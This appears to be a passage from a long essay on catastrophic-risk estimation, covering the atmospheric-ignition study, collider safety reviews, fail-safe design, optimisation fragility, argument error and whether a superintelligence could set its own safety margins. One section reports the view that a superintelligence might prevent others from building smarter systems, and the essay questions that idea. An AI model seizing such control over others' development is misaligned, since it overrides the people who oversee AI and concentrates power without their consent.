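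Fast AI models also let engineers simulate far more weather than anyone has recorded. Paciorek and Cooley (2025), in *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*, ran one for 10,560 simulated years to study the kind of rainstorm that dams have to survive. The wettest simulated days were wetter than any in the 83-year record that supplied most of the training data. The simulation was long enough to count how often a 1-in-1,000-year downpour occurred and check statistical methods against that count. The most common method, which fits a curve to the wettest day of each year, overestimated badly in the wettest places.

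In 56 percent of the map squares, however, the simulated rainfall appeared to have an upper limit, whereas earlier studies had generally found a heavy tail with no limit. Those studies may have been wrong because they included too many moderately wet days. Or the AI model may be wrong about the worst storms, and simulating another 10,000 years with it would not reveal the error. Paciorek and Cooley call the model's resemblance to real weather a "critical assumption".

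A designer can also search for possible disasters instead of waiting for one to happen. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with a forecast of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and adjusted its initial conditions step by step to bring the storm's path closer to that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the US East Coast in 2012. Small changes were enough to produce a Sandy-like track, and the altered storm's central pressure fell more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's, which usually means stronger winds. The method also worked on four other hurricanes. The atmosphere's sensitivity to small changes makes long forecasts unreliable, but it helps this kind of search because many possible disasters are only small changes away from ordinary weather.

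### Igniting the atmosphere

The best historical example of foresight comes from the wartime programme that built the Hanford reactor. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If that fusion released enough heat to make more nitrogen fuse, the whole atmosphere could burn.

According to Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024), Teller and George Gamow worked out in 1938 how to calculate the rate of fusion inside stars, and Teller's group later used the same method to study fusion in the air. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, but Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance of a runaway reaction was very low. The first bomb test went ahead in July 1945.

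Teller wrote up the argument a year later with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. A fire spreads only if it produces heat faster than it loses it. Very hot air loses energy because its electrons give off X-rays, which pass easily through the surrounding air. The three could calculate this loss but could not reliably calculate how much heat fusion would produce, so they chose values that exaggerated the danger. In the harshest version, they assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would fuse, however strongly their electric charges pushed them apart, and that every fusion would release the largest plausible amount of energy.

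They called the ratio of the loss to the gain the safety factor. It stayed above 1 at every temperature, which meant the fire would go out. Its lowest value was only about 1.6, but that was at roughly 100 billion degrees, and a nuclear explosion heats the air to a few million. They also found that in a very large fireball the X-rays would collide with hot electrons on the way out and carry off even more energy.

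This method required only an upper limit on the unknown number. In the early 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge measured the number with an accelerator built for the purpose and found that the probability of fusion was lower than Teller's group had assumed. Physicists had thus identified a hazard from theory and put an upper limit on it without an experiment, and measurement later confirmed the limit.

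The study still left out the radioactive carbon-14 that forms when neutrons from a bomb hit nitrogen. Wiescher and Langanke note that nuclear tests doubled the atmosphere's share of carbon-14 in the 1960s. This did not threaten the whole atmosphere, but no one would have learned of the increase from the study. Eight years after the report, Los Alamos also left a reaction out of its best estimate for Bravo. Teller and his co-authors asked for further work because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

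*Don't Worry*, a blog post by Anders Sandberg, who helped write *Probing the Improbable*, discusses a 1940 *Scientific American* article that played down the danger of uranium chain reactions two years before the Berkeley meeting. French physicists had found that a reaction in a large mass of uranium under water died out, and the article reported that most scientists thought this was probably true in general. Fermi's graphite pile proved them wrong in 1942, because graphite slows neutrons without absorbing many of them.

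Sandberg concludes that evidence from known conditions applies to new ones only if nobody can change the conditions, if the result extrapolates smoothly, or if the danger really depends on the thing that seems impossible. The French result applied to one arrangement of uranium and water, but engineers could build others. The ignition study covered every temperature, so a bigger bomb could not heat the air beyond the range studied.

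Sandberg also recommends designing for the most awkward possibility, for example by standing as far as possible from a new explosive. Teller's group did this with its unknown numbers. For AI, Sandberg concludes that people should assume a dangerous AI might be extremely capable, but should not count on a very capable AI to solve their safety problems, such as by monitoring another one.

### Safety without prediction

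Several readers of Heninger and Johnson responded to the argument from chaos by saying that people deal with unpredictable systems all the time, for example by building houses that can withstand whatever weather comes. An expert pinball player tries to keep the ball where the flippers can control it, rather than calculating where it will be after 12 bounces. One reader suggested that a superintelligence asked to solve a problem for people would choose a plan that did not depend on predicting the unpredictable.

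Feedback control is the most familiar way to do this. A controller measures the state of a system, compares it with the desired state, and acts to reduce the difference. A person balancing a metre-long stick on one palm does the same. If the stick leans slightly and the hand stays still, the lean doubles about every 0.18 seconds. People take around 0.2 seconds to react, so the lean has roughly doubled by then, and the hand can still correct it. On a 10-centimetre pencil the lean grows about elevenfold in the same time, so hardly anyone can balance one. The person with the stick does not need to know whether a draught or a tremor caused the lean, only to respond before it becomes too large.

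A machine that reacted in a thousandth of a second could also balance the pencil. Such speed would let an AI manage more unstable systems without foreseeing what will disturb them. But the controller has to measure the quantity that is going wrong and have some way to correct it. Nobody could retrieve the fallout at Bikini once the cloud had formed. As another participant in the same discussion pointed out, control of a chaotic system also has to be continuous, because the system soon stops behaving as intended if it loses contact with its controller.

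A fail-safe default, such as the dead man's handle, deals with that loss of contact. The automatic air brake, which George Westinghouse developed for trains in the 1870s, uses air pressure in a pipe running the length of the train to keep the brakes off. If a hose bursts or a carriage breaks loose, the pressure falls and the brakes come on.

The opposite arrangement, brakes that need air pressure to stay on, contributed to a disaster in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013. An engineer left an oil train on a slope above the town with too few hand brakes set, so the train depended on the locomotive's air brakes. Firefighters dealing with an engine fire shut the locomotive down. The pressure leaked away, and the train ran into the town and killed 47 people.

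A fail-safe default requires a safe state to fall back to. A train can stop, but an aeroplane in flight can't. An AI that runs a power grid may be more like the aeroplane, because switching it off could cause the harm people want to avoid.

Layered defences, such as the copper, clay and rock in Sweden's plan for nuclear waste, also protect against causes of failure that no one listed, as long as no single cause defeats every barrier.

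Designers can also keep a system out of the chaotic regime. Water that moves slowly enough through a pipe flows smoothly, and if something knocks the pipe, the disturbance dies away. Faster water becomes turbulent, and small disturbances grow. An engineer who needs a steady flow can keep the water slow, and then hardly needs to think about what might knock the pipe.

These methods answer part of the argument from learning, which rests on the assumption that an agent needs a history of failures before it can act reliably. With good feedback, an agent can do an unfamiliar task in small steps, observing and correcting each one. But the methods also reduce performance. Slow water delivers less, a train with automatic brakes stops for a harmless leak, and an AI that takes small reversible steps gets less done.

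### Waiting before building a successor

An AI that could not simulate a smarter successor could also put off building one until it had finished its risk analysis. If civilisation could last a trillion years, a delay of 1,000 years would use up a billionth of that time. On that arithmetic, the AI should wait if waiting reduces the chance of ruining everything by more than one in a billion.

This assumes that distant benefits count as much as immediate ones, which few companies or governments accept. It also assumes that more thinking would reduce the risk, which is plausible for mistakes in a calculation. But if the AI lacks a concept, as the mathematician of 1890 lacked the neutron, a thousand years of thought might not help unless it also ran new experiments, which can be dangerous themselves.

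The largest assumption is about competition. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that a rival builds a successor first, and a 50 percent chance that the rival's hasty version causes a catastrophe. Each year of waiting then adds about 2.5 percentage points of risk from the rival, so delay makes sense only while it cuts the AI's own risk faster than that. The chance that the rival gets there first reaches 40 percent after ten years and is close to 100 percent after 1,000.

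The argument's supporters recognize this difficulty and expect a wise superintelligence to find ways to prevent others from building smarter systems. But that would give one system, or an alliance that controlled it, power over AI development everywhere, and people would have to trust that system or alliance before the risk analysis was complete. Without such control, the prospects for patience depend on how willing competitors are to wait. On race pressure, *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation* says that AI companies were willing to delay releases by months, but that it was unclear whether this was enough.

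### Highly optimised tolerance

The main objection to this optimistic case is that skilful design can itself create fragility. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, the physicist Carlson and the control engineer Doyle illustrate this with an imaginary forest on a grid. Each square holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands somewhere and burns every tree connected to the one it hits. The forester knows where sparks are likely to land and wants as many trees as possible to survive on average.

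If the forester planted trees at random on more than about 59 percent of the squares, most of the trees would join into one huge cluster that a single spark could destroy. If the forester instead plans the layout and leaves lines of empty squares as firebreaks, more than 90 percent of the squares on a 32 by 32 grid can still hold a living tree after an average spark.

Each firebreak takes up space where trees could grow, so the best plan puts many of them where sparks are common and few where sparks are rare. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) derived the exact rule for two dimensions, in which the best size for a patch of trees is proportional to the probability of a spark there raised to the power of minus two-thirds. Where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, the patches are 100 times larger. The expected loss per unit area there is still only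 a tenth as large, so the plan looks safe.

Suppose the climate changes and sparks become as common in the quiet region as in the busy one. Each spark there burns 100 times as many trees. A tiny flaw can also do great damage, because one tree growing in a firebreak lets fire into the next patch. Random forests aren't sensitive in this way, since nobody arranged them around a particular pattern of sparks. Fire sizes in the optimised forest also have a heavy-tailed distribution, even when the distribution of sparks is light-tailed.

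Carlson and Doyle see the same pattern in power grids, living cells, computer networks and water pipes. Smooth, straight pipes can carry water without turbulence about 100 times faster than rough, winding pipes of the same width, but at those speeds a little roughness or vibration can upset the flow. In *Complexity and robustness* (2002), they argue that complex systems inevitably combine robustness with fragility in this way.

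They also list the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its guidance software came from the smaller Ariane 4. To save computing time, the programmers had left some number conversions unprotected, including one for a value they thought could not get too large on Ariane 4's flight path. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, the value overflowed, and the rocket destroyed itself less than a minute after launch.

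Better optimisation is a problem for the optimists because it can remove the slack that protects against unforeseen hazards. Given the data available in 1944, a perfect optimiser at Hanford might have stopped at Wigner's 1,500 fuel tubes and left out the extra ones that saved the reactor. A superintelligence that foresaw many hazards could likewise build systems with hardly any allowance for those it missed.

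Carlson and Doyle themselves suggest backing off from the peak as a remedy. Newman and colleagues worked out how much yield this gives up. They replaced the forester who wants the highest average with one who especially dislikes large losses. In one version, losing 90 percent of the forest counts as about 140 times worse than losing half. This forester makes the largest patches much smaller. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900, and to 0.888 for an even more cautious forester, while the chance of losing everything went to zero. They conjecture that smaller patches would also limit the damage from a faulty firebreak or a change in where sparks land, but they did not test this.

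Doubt about where sparks will land has a similar effect. Suppose half of the forest is busy with sparks and half is quiet, and the forester allows a 1 percent chance that sparks are equally likely everywhere. By Newman and colleagues' rule, the patches in the quiet half should then be about 30 times larger than those in the busy half, not 100 times. A capable designer that took its own possible errors seriously would therefore build in slack without being told to. Fragility follows from pursuing the best average result while trusting one's own forecast, so it is not an inevitable result of intelligence. An AI company under pressure from rivals might still want the extra 1.6 points of yield.

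The cautious forester also assumes that fire spreads only from one tree to its neighbour. In real wildfires, the wind can carry burning embers more than a kilometre, over any firebreak in the plan.

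## Can a reasoner estimate the chance that its own model is wrong?

A forester who allows a 1 percent chance that the forecast of sparks is wrong plants a safer forest, but cannot learn from the forecast whether the right figure is 1 percent, 10 percent or 1 in 10,000. A superintelligence setting its own safety margins would face the same problem. Its allowance for unforeseen hazards would depend on its estimate of the chance that its model was wrong, and it would have to make that estimate with the same mind that built the model.

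### Adding the chance of error to a risk estimate

Suppose the writers of a report on a new technology put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is only the chance of a catastrophe if the argument in the report is sound. Call the catastrophe X and the soundness of the argument A. A catastrophe can happen with the argument sound or with the argument flawed. Both cannot be true at once, so the two probabilities add up to the total:

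P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

The report gives only P(X given A), the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is sound. The reader has to look elsewhere for the probability that the argument is flawed, P(not A), and the chance of a catastrophe in that case, P(X given not A).

Suppose that one in a thousand arguments as solid as this one turns out to be flawed, and that a flaw would probably not matter, so the chance of a catastrophe given a flaw is only one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound then adds just under one in a billion to the probability of a catastrophe, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed.

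Even one in a thousand may be too low. Journals retract about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but a statistical model that Ord and colleagues cite suggests that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Journals also fail to retract many flawed papers. But physics may be less prone to error than medicine.

Ord and colleagues split argument error into three parts. The theory is the general science behind an argument, the model applies that science to the case at hand, and the calculation produces the numbers. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age failed in its theory because nobody knew about radioactivity, and the Castle Bravo yield estimate failed in its model. A calculation error destroyed NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, when one program supplied figures in imperial units and another read them as metric.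 If calculation errors are independent of the rest, then

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct).

"Adequate" is a weaker condition than "true". Newtonian mechanics is false, but it is adequate for a bridge.

When Edward Teller's group calculated whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the air, it exaggerated the danger in every number it did not know. These worst-case assumptions protected its conclusion against errors in those numbers, but not against a process missing from the equations.

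### Does the formula prove too much?

Correcting a flaw in the report could lower the estimated risk, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall, so nearly any correction raises it. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, a blog post on the same idea, describes an exception. In a lottery with a billion players, Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion, and doubts about the lottery do not raise it, because a crooked organiser has no more reason to favour Bob than anyone else. The possibility that an argument is wrong matters when the argument lowered the probability from a higher starting point.

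Another objection is that the formula would rule out every action, since nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the risks cancel. This reply would not help someone building a superintelligence, because people have described several ways such a system could cause a disaster.

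The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, and a 10 percent chance that they are right and the estimate should be one in a million. The overall estimate is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure. Serious doubt about the method therefore removes only part of the correction.

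The forum post *Advancing Certainty*, however, argues that people who worry about overconfidence often overcorrect. An engineer who treated every calculation as worthless would have no basis for choosing one design over another.

### Thirty steps at RHIC

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. A strangelet with a negative charge could in theory attract nuclei, absorb them and grow until it had consumed the Earth.

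The Moon has survived billions of years of cosmic rays with energies similar to RHIC's, but Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) argue in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* that this does not by itself show the collider is safe. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray on the Moon would move at nearly the speed of light and would probably break up before it stopped. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet made there might be almost at rest and survive.

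Dar and colleagues considered the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into the gas that forms new stars, and a star containing one would blow up much like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so the collisions must hardly ever make strangelets. Dar and colleagues concluded that the risk was below 2 in a billion for each year the collider ran.

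Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in this argument. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 percent, which is more than a million times the reported risk.

*Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, by the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2000), identified a gap in the case for the collider's safety. A strangelet that lasted longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years could still destroy the Earth, yet almost none of those made in space would last long enough to reach a star. The absence of extra supernovae would then be no evidence that RHIC was safe. Kent added that every such limit depends on physical assumptions, so people should trust a limit of one in a billion no more than they trust those assumptions.

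Kent (2003) showed in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that physicists also misread their own numbers. Dar and colleagues had written that their limit on the risk, 2 in a billion a year, made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But over that period the limit adds up to 100 percent, so it did not rule out a catastrophe. The first version of Brookhaven's official review described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as a comfortable margin of error. The reviewers withdrew that description after Kent objected.

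Five years after RHIC began running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) identified a different flaw in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* It mainly affected the argument about vacuum decay, the possibility that a violent collision might tip empty space into a lower-energy state. The change would spread outwards in a bubble at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The official review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, compared about 10⁴⁷ natural collisions in the part of the universe that could have affected the Earth with the 2 × 10¹¹ that RHIC would add, and put the chance of disaster below 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that observers would find their own past free of bubbles however common bubbles were, because a bubble that reached them would have destroyed them. Their survival therefore does not show that bubbles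 are rare.

Tegmark and Bostrom offered a new argument from the Earth's age. If bubbles were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They inferred that such catastrophes strike a given place less than once in a billion years, and that the risk from colliders is below 10⁻¹² a year. This limit is more than twenty powers of ten higher than the one it replaced.

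Kent then corrected this correction in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*. He argued that the Earth's late formation is evidence only about catastrophes that would also have stopped planets from forming, as a vacuum bubble would have but an asteroid or a strangelet would not. He added that, on the most cautious assumptions, a collider might pose a tenth of the natural risk rather than a thousandth.

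*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), a legal study, emphasises that none of these mistakes implies that RHIC was likely to destroy the Earth. In their revised review, Jaffe and colleagues based their case on theory, which makes it unlikely that dangerous strangelets can exist or that a collider could produce them. Still, experts checking whether a machine could end the world made several errors, some of which lasted for years. That is hard to reconcile with an error rate anywhere near one in a billion.

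### Backup arguments at the LHC

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) raised a similar worry in 2008, about microscopic black holes. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays had already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth. Some people in an online discussion had used this kind of argument to put the risk at around one in 10²⁵. But the argument has a loophole like the one in the Moon argument. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while one made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay. According to *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, anyone who is 99 percent sure that an argument is sound should let it lower their estimate of the risk by a factor of only about a hundred.

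The remedy is to add arguments that do not fail together. If two arguments support the same conclusion, then

P(both fail) = P(the first fails) × P(the second fails, given that the first has failed).

In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) gave three arguments that microscopic black holes would not endanger the Earth. The first is that black holes this small should evaporate almost at once by emitting Hawking radiation. Physicists had never observed that radiation, so the second argument assumes that it does not exist. Most of the black holes would start with an electric charge, and Ellis and colleagues explain that they would probably keep it, because the process that would drain it depends on much the same physics as Hawking radiation. Billions of charged black holes made by cosmic rays would then have stopped inside the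 Earth and the Sun without doing visible harm. The third argument assumes that there is no Hawking radiation but that the black holes somehow lose their charge anyway. Cosmic rays would then have made black holes that lodged in white dwarfs, which are far denser than the Earth. Any that could consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed those stars, but astronomers can see white dwarfs that are billions of years old.

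If each of three arguments has a 1 percent chance of failing, and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a common-cause failure, in which one shared mistake defeats all three, the chance that all three fail rises to about 1 in 1,000. Adding more arguments with the same weakness would barely change it. An AI that asked a hundred copies of itself to check its work would have this problem, because the copies would miss the same things it did.

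Ord and colleagues praised the layered argument for the LHC's safety but wanted more assurance before the collider started. About 6.5 billion people were then alive, so keeping the expected deaths from an error in the argument below 1,000 required the chance of a serious flaw, multiplied by the chance of disaster given that flaw, to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a serious flaw was 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15 percent. They saw no argument for a figure that low.

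### A reasoner that makes fewer mistakes

A superintelligence would presumably make far fewer errors than physicists do. Suppose it gets only one argument in a million wrong. The table applies the formula to four cases, with round numbers for illustration.

| Case | P(X given A) | P(not A) | P(X given not A) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People assess a plan | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
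| A superintelligence assesses the same plan | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in a billion |
| It finds a plan that looks a million times safer | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
| It plans an experiment unlike anything tried before | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 million |

Better reasoning makes the same plan about 500 times safer than it was with human reasoners. But a further plan that looks another million times safer is really only twice as safe, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from errors in the argument. In the last case, the superintelligence attempts something so new that a flaw in its reasoning would often be disastrous, which cancels much of the benefit of its accuracy.

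The superintelligence might also use longer arguments. An argument with a million steps and a 1 in a billion chance of error at each step has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a mistake, the same as the human report.

The three parts of argument error also would not all shrink at the same rate. A faster and more careful mind could make calculation errors extremely rare and compare many more models. But errors of theory depend partly on which experiments anyone has done. The imaginary mathematician who examined a graphite pile with the data of 1890 could have calculated perfectly and still missed the chain reaction.

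A reasoner can estimate P(not A), the chance that its argument is wrong, by counting how often earlier arguments of the same kind turned out to be wrong. But the count includes only discovered errors. Ord and colleagues add that no argument can fully account for its own possible failure, because that would require a higher-level argument, which could also be flawed.

A designer can also lower the total risk by reducing P(X given not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is wrong, as lifeboats do for a supposedly unsinkable ship. This doesn't require an accurate estimate of P(not A), which makes it attractive to a reasoner that doubts its own estimate.

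### Learning when every hypothesis is false

Evidence might still correct a flawed model. In Bayesian learning, a reasoner assigns a probability to each hypothesis in a set, then raises or lowers it according to how well the hypothesis predicts what happens. Enough data will normally lead the reasoner to the true hypothesis if the set includes it, which is not the case under model misspecification.

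Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when none of a reasoner's hypotheses is true, its belief ends up on the one closest to the truth, or on several if they tie. Closest here means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is roughly how much worse a hypothesis predicts the data, on average, than the truth does.

Suppose a coin lands heads half the time, but a reasoner considers only two possible rates, 40 percent and 70 percent. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the reasoner favours 40 percent by about 800 to 1. After 200 tosses with 100 heads, the odds are more than 600,000 to 1, so the reasoner is almost certain that the rate is 40 percent, which is false.

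Berk also showed that a reasoner's belief may never settle. If a coin is fair but the reasoner considers only a 40 percent or a 60 percent chance of heads, the two hypotheses are equally wrong, and the reasoner favours whichever matches the side that is ahead. After 10,000 tosses one side typically leads by about 100, which is enough to make the reasoner virtually certain of one hypothesis. A later swing can make it just as certain of the other.

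A careful reasoner would notice that something was wrong. If the chance of heads were 40 percent, 10,000 tosses should produce about 4,000 heads, give or take about 50, and 5,000 would be extremely unlikely. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses the reasoner is considering, so the reasoner must check this separately. The check works where data are plentiful, but safety margins often depend on events for which there are almost no data.

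Suppose the loads on the cable that breaks at 20 tonnes follow a lognormal curve, but the engineer considers only normal curves. With more readings, the engineer will settle on the normal curve with the same average and spread as the loads, which makes a breaking load look more than five hundred times rarer than it is. More data won't correct this error as long as the engineer considers only normal curves. A few hundred readings would show that the loads are lopsided, and the engineer could then consider other curves. But a new curve could also be wrong about loads larger than any on record, because there would be no readings to check it against.

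Misspecification can cause more trouble than in the coin example. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, applied standard linear models, which assume the noise level is constant, to data whose noise level varied. As the data accumulated, Bayesian inference gave high probability to worse and more complicated models. Their fix gives each observation less weight than Bayes' rule does and sets how much less from the data.

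Whether this sort of repair works depends on the case. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) reports that underweighting new evidence by a fixed power leads to the same long-run beliefs as Bayes' rule, while a different non-Bayesian rule reaches the right causal model where a Bayesian learner fails. To choose between these rules, a reasoner would have to know something about how its model was wrong.

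### An agent smaller than its world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency* why a superintelligence could not escape misspecification by considering every possible hypothesis. An agent larger than its environment could hold a complete model of it, or of every form it might take. But a real agent is part of the world it is trying to model, so a complete model would have to include a model of the agent as large as the agent itself. Every hypothesis that such an agent can hold therefore leaves something out.

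Bayes' rule still offers a limited guarantee. If an agent gives a hypothesis a starting probability of 1 in 1,000, the probability it assigns to any sequence of events, however long, is at least a thousandth of what the hypothesis assigns. Over a long run, the agent will therefore not predict much worse than the best hypothesis on its list. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent's probabilities may still not match real frequencies, its estimates of averages may be badly off, and it may misidentify what causes what. A designer needs to get all three right to size a safety margin.

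An agent could also know the true laws of physics but be unable to work out what follows from them. Demski and Garrabrant call this logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every consequence of its beliefs, so it leaves this uncertainty out. An AI that understood each part of its successor perfectly might still be uncertain about what the successor would do.

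Other agents make the problem worse, since each may be trying to model the rest. An agent's hypotheses contain a "grain of truth" if they give the other agents' real behaviour at least some probability. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that a class of agents can satisfy this condition even when they face others of equal power. The proof uses a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about what programs will output, including programs that consult the oracle. Demski and Garrabrant note that such agents need unlimited processing power. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that treat themselves as part of the universe they predict. It finds that they learn to predict themselves and one another correctly if their hypotheses contain a grain of truth from the start.

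A safety margin can hold even when all of the reasoner's hypotheses are false, because the model only has to be adequate for the quantities that matter. A bridge engineer's model, for example, ignores individual atoms, and bridges still stand. But an agent smaller than its world has to judge which quantities matter, and it has no guarantee of judging correctly.

### Allowing for possibilities not yet thought of

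One response is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "something I have not thought of", to the list. But the catch-all makes no predictions, so the reasoner cannot use Bayes' rule to update its probability in the normal way. Some economists and philosophers have developed theories of unawareness to deal with this problem.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism. When an agent discovers a new possibility, it takes probability from the old ones in proportion, so their ratios stay the same. Suppose an engineer thinks that if a bridge breaks, there is a 75 percent chance the cause will be fatigue and a 25 percent chance it will be corrosion. The engineer then learns that steel can turn brittle in the cold and gives this a 20 percent probability. Fatigue falls to 60 percent and corrosion to 20. Karni and Vierø later extended their theory to agents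 who expect such discoveries. Such an agent assigns a value to the outcome it cannot describe, which reflects how much it fears or welcomes the unknown.

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a discovery can be a good reason to change the old ratios. For example, the engineer might realise that cold had caused several breaks that inspectors had blamed on fatigue, and should then lower the probability of fatigue by a larger proportion than that of corrosion. They accept that an agent can plan for discoveries it cannot yet describe. Their work and Karni and Vierø's help an agent reason consistently about the unknown, but the agent still has to get the probability of the catch-all from somewhere else.

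An agent can also shrink the catch-all by imagining disasters. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible AI catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those somebody has imagined but nobody has seen, and those that have happened. It proposes that some teams write detailed scenarios while separate teams of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. Insurers in a US terrorism insurance programme already have to do something similar. In one exercise, they estimated their losses from a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. A superintelligence could write millions of such scenarios, but only using concepts it already had.

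The best partial method for estimating the chance that a reasoner's own model is wrong is a formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing formula estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If engineers have recorded 10,000 incidents, and 20 types appear only once, the estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new type is 20 divided by 10,000, or 0.2 percent.

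This works because the engineers can pick one of the 10,000 incidents at random and treat it as if it had not happened yet. The chance that it is one of the 20 whose types are missing from the other 9,999 is 0.2 percent. The engineers do not need to know anything about the missing types.

If the 10,000 incidents happened over 10 million hours of operation, new types are appearing about twice per million hours. Engineers who fixed every recorded type would still see new ones at roughly that rate, which is 20 times too high for ultra-high reliability.

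The estimate fails when conditions change, because it assumes that the next incident will come from the same source as the earlier ones. Ten thousand incidents from an AI that answers office email are little help in predicting what will go wrong when the same AI runs a power grid, or when a more capable successor takes over the email. The formula also gives no useful estimate for a system with little or no record. Before the Bravo test, the only recorded fallout pattern from so large an explosion was from the Mike test. That is one type seen once, so the formula gives 100 percent.

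Even under steady conditions, the formula estimates how often new types of incident will appear, not how much damage they will do. The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers sort incidents. If they split "valve failure" into a dozen kinds, more types will appear only once, and the estimate will rise.

### Choosing the plan that looks safest

Even a reasoner whose errors are unbiased will usually underestimate the risk of the plan it chooses. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006.

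Suppose an AI compares 100 plans, each with a true 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. Its estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, and about two-thirds of them are within a factor of three of the truth. If the AI picks the plan with the lowest estimate, it picks the one whose risk it has underestimated most. With errors of this size, that estimate is typically about 18 times too low, so the chosen plan appears to have a 1 in 18,000 chance of disaster.

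Comparing more plans makes the optimizer's curse worse. With 10,000 plans, the one that looks safest appears to have a risk of about 1 in 84,000, but its real risk is still 1 in 1,000. Better estimates help, but a more capable designer will probably also consider more plans. If its errors were half as large on a logarithmic scale, most of its estimates would be within a factor of 1.8 of the truth. But if it compared a million plans, the one that looked safest would still appear about 16 times safer than it was.

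A reasoner can correct for this by pulling each estimate towards what is typical for such plans. Suppose the real risks also vary around 1 in 1,000, as widely as the errors do. The best-looking of 100 plans would appear to have a risk of about 1 in 59,000, but its real risk would typically be about 1 in 7,700. Choosing it is still sensible, since it is nearly eight times safer than the average plan. A reasoner that knew how widely the risks and the errors varied could calculate the 1 in 7,700 and set its safety margin to match.

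But the correction requires a good estimate of how the risks and errors vary, and Demski and Garrabrant warn that it is trustworthy only if the reasoner's hypotheses include the truth. They also describe a more dangerous version of the problem, in which a hard enough search leads to plans unlike any the reasoner has met, so its usual errors don't indicate how wrong it might be about them. They ask whether a reasoner can trust its beliefs to reveal the faults in a plan it has optimised to look good by those same beliefs.

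One proposal is for the reasoner to search less hard for the best plan. AI researcher Jessica Taylor's quantiliser starts from a set of plans that people have reason to trust on average, ranks them, and picks at random from the best-looking 1 percent. If the reasoner underestimates the risk of the trusted plans by an average of 1 in 100,000, the average underestimate for the chosen plan can be at most 1 in 1,000, because at worst the top 1 percent of plans account for all the error. The designer still has to find a trustworthy set of plans and estimate its average error. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent that chooses this way has no special reason to build successors that do the same.

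## Can testing measure failures rarer than anything yet observed?

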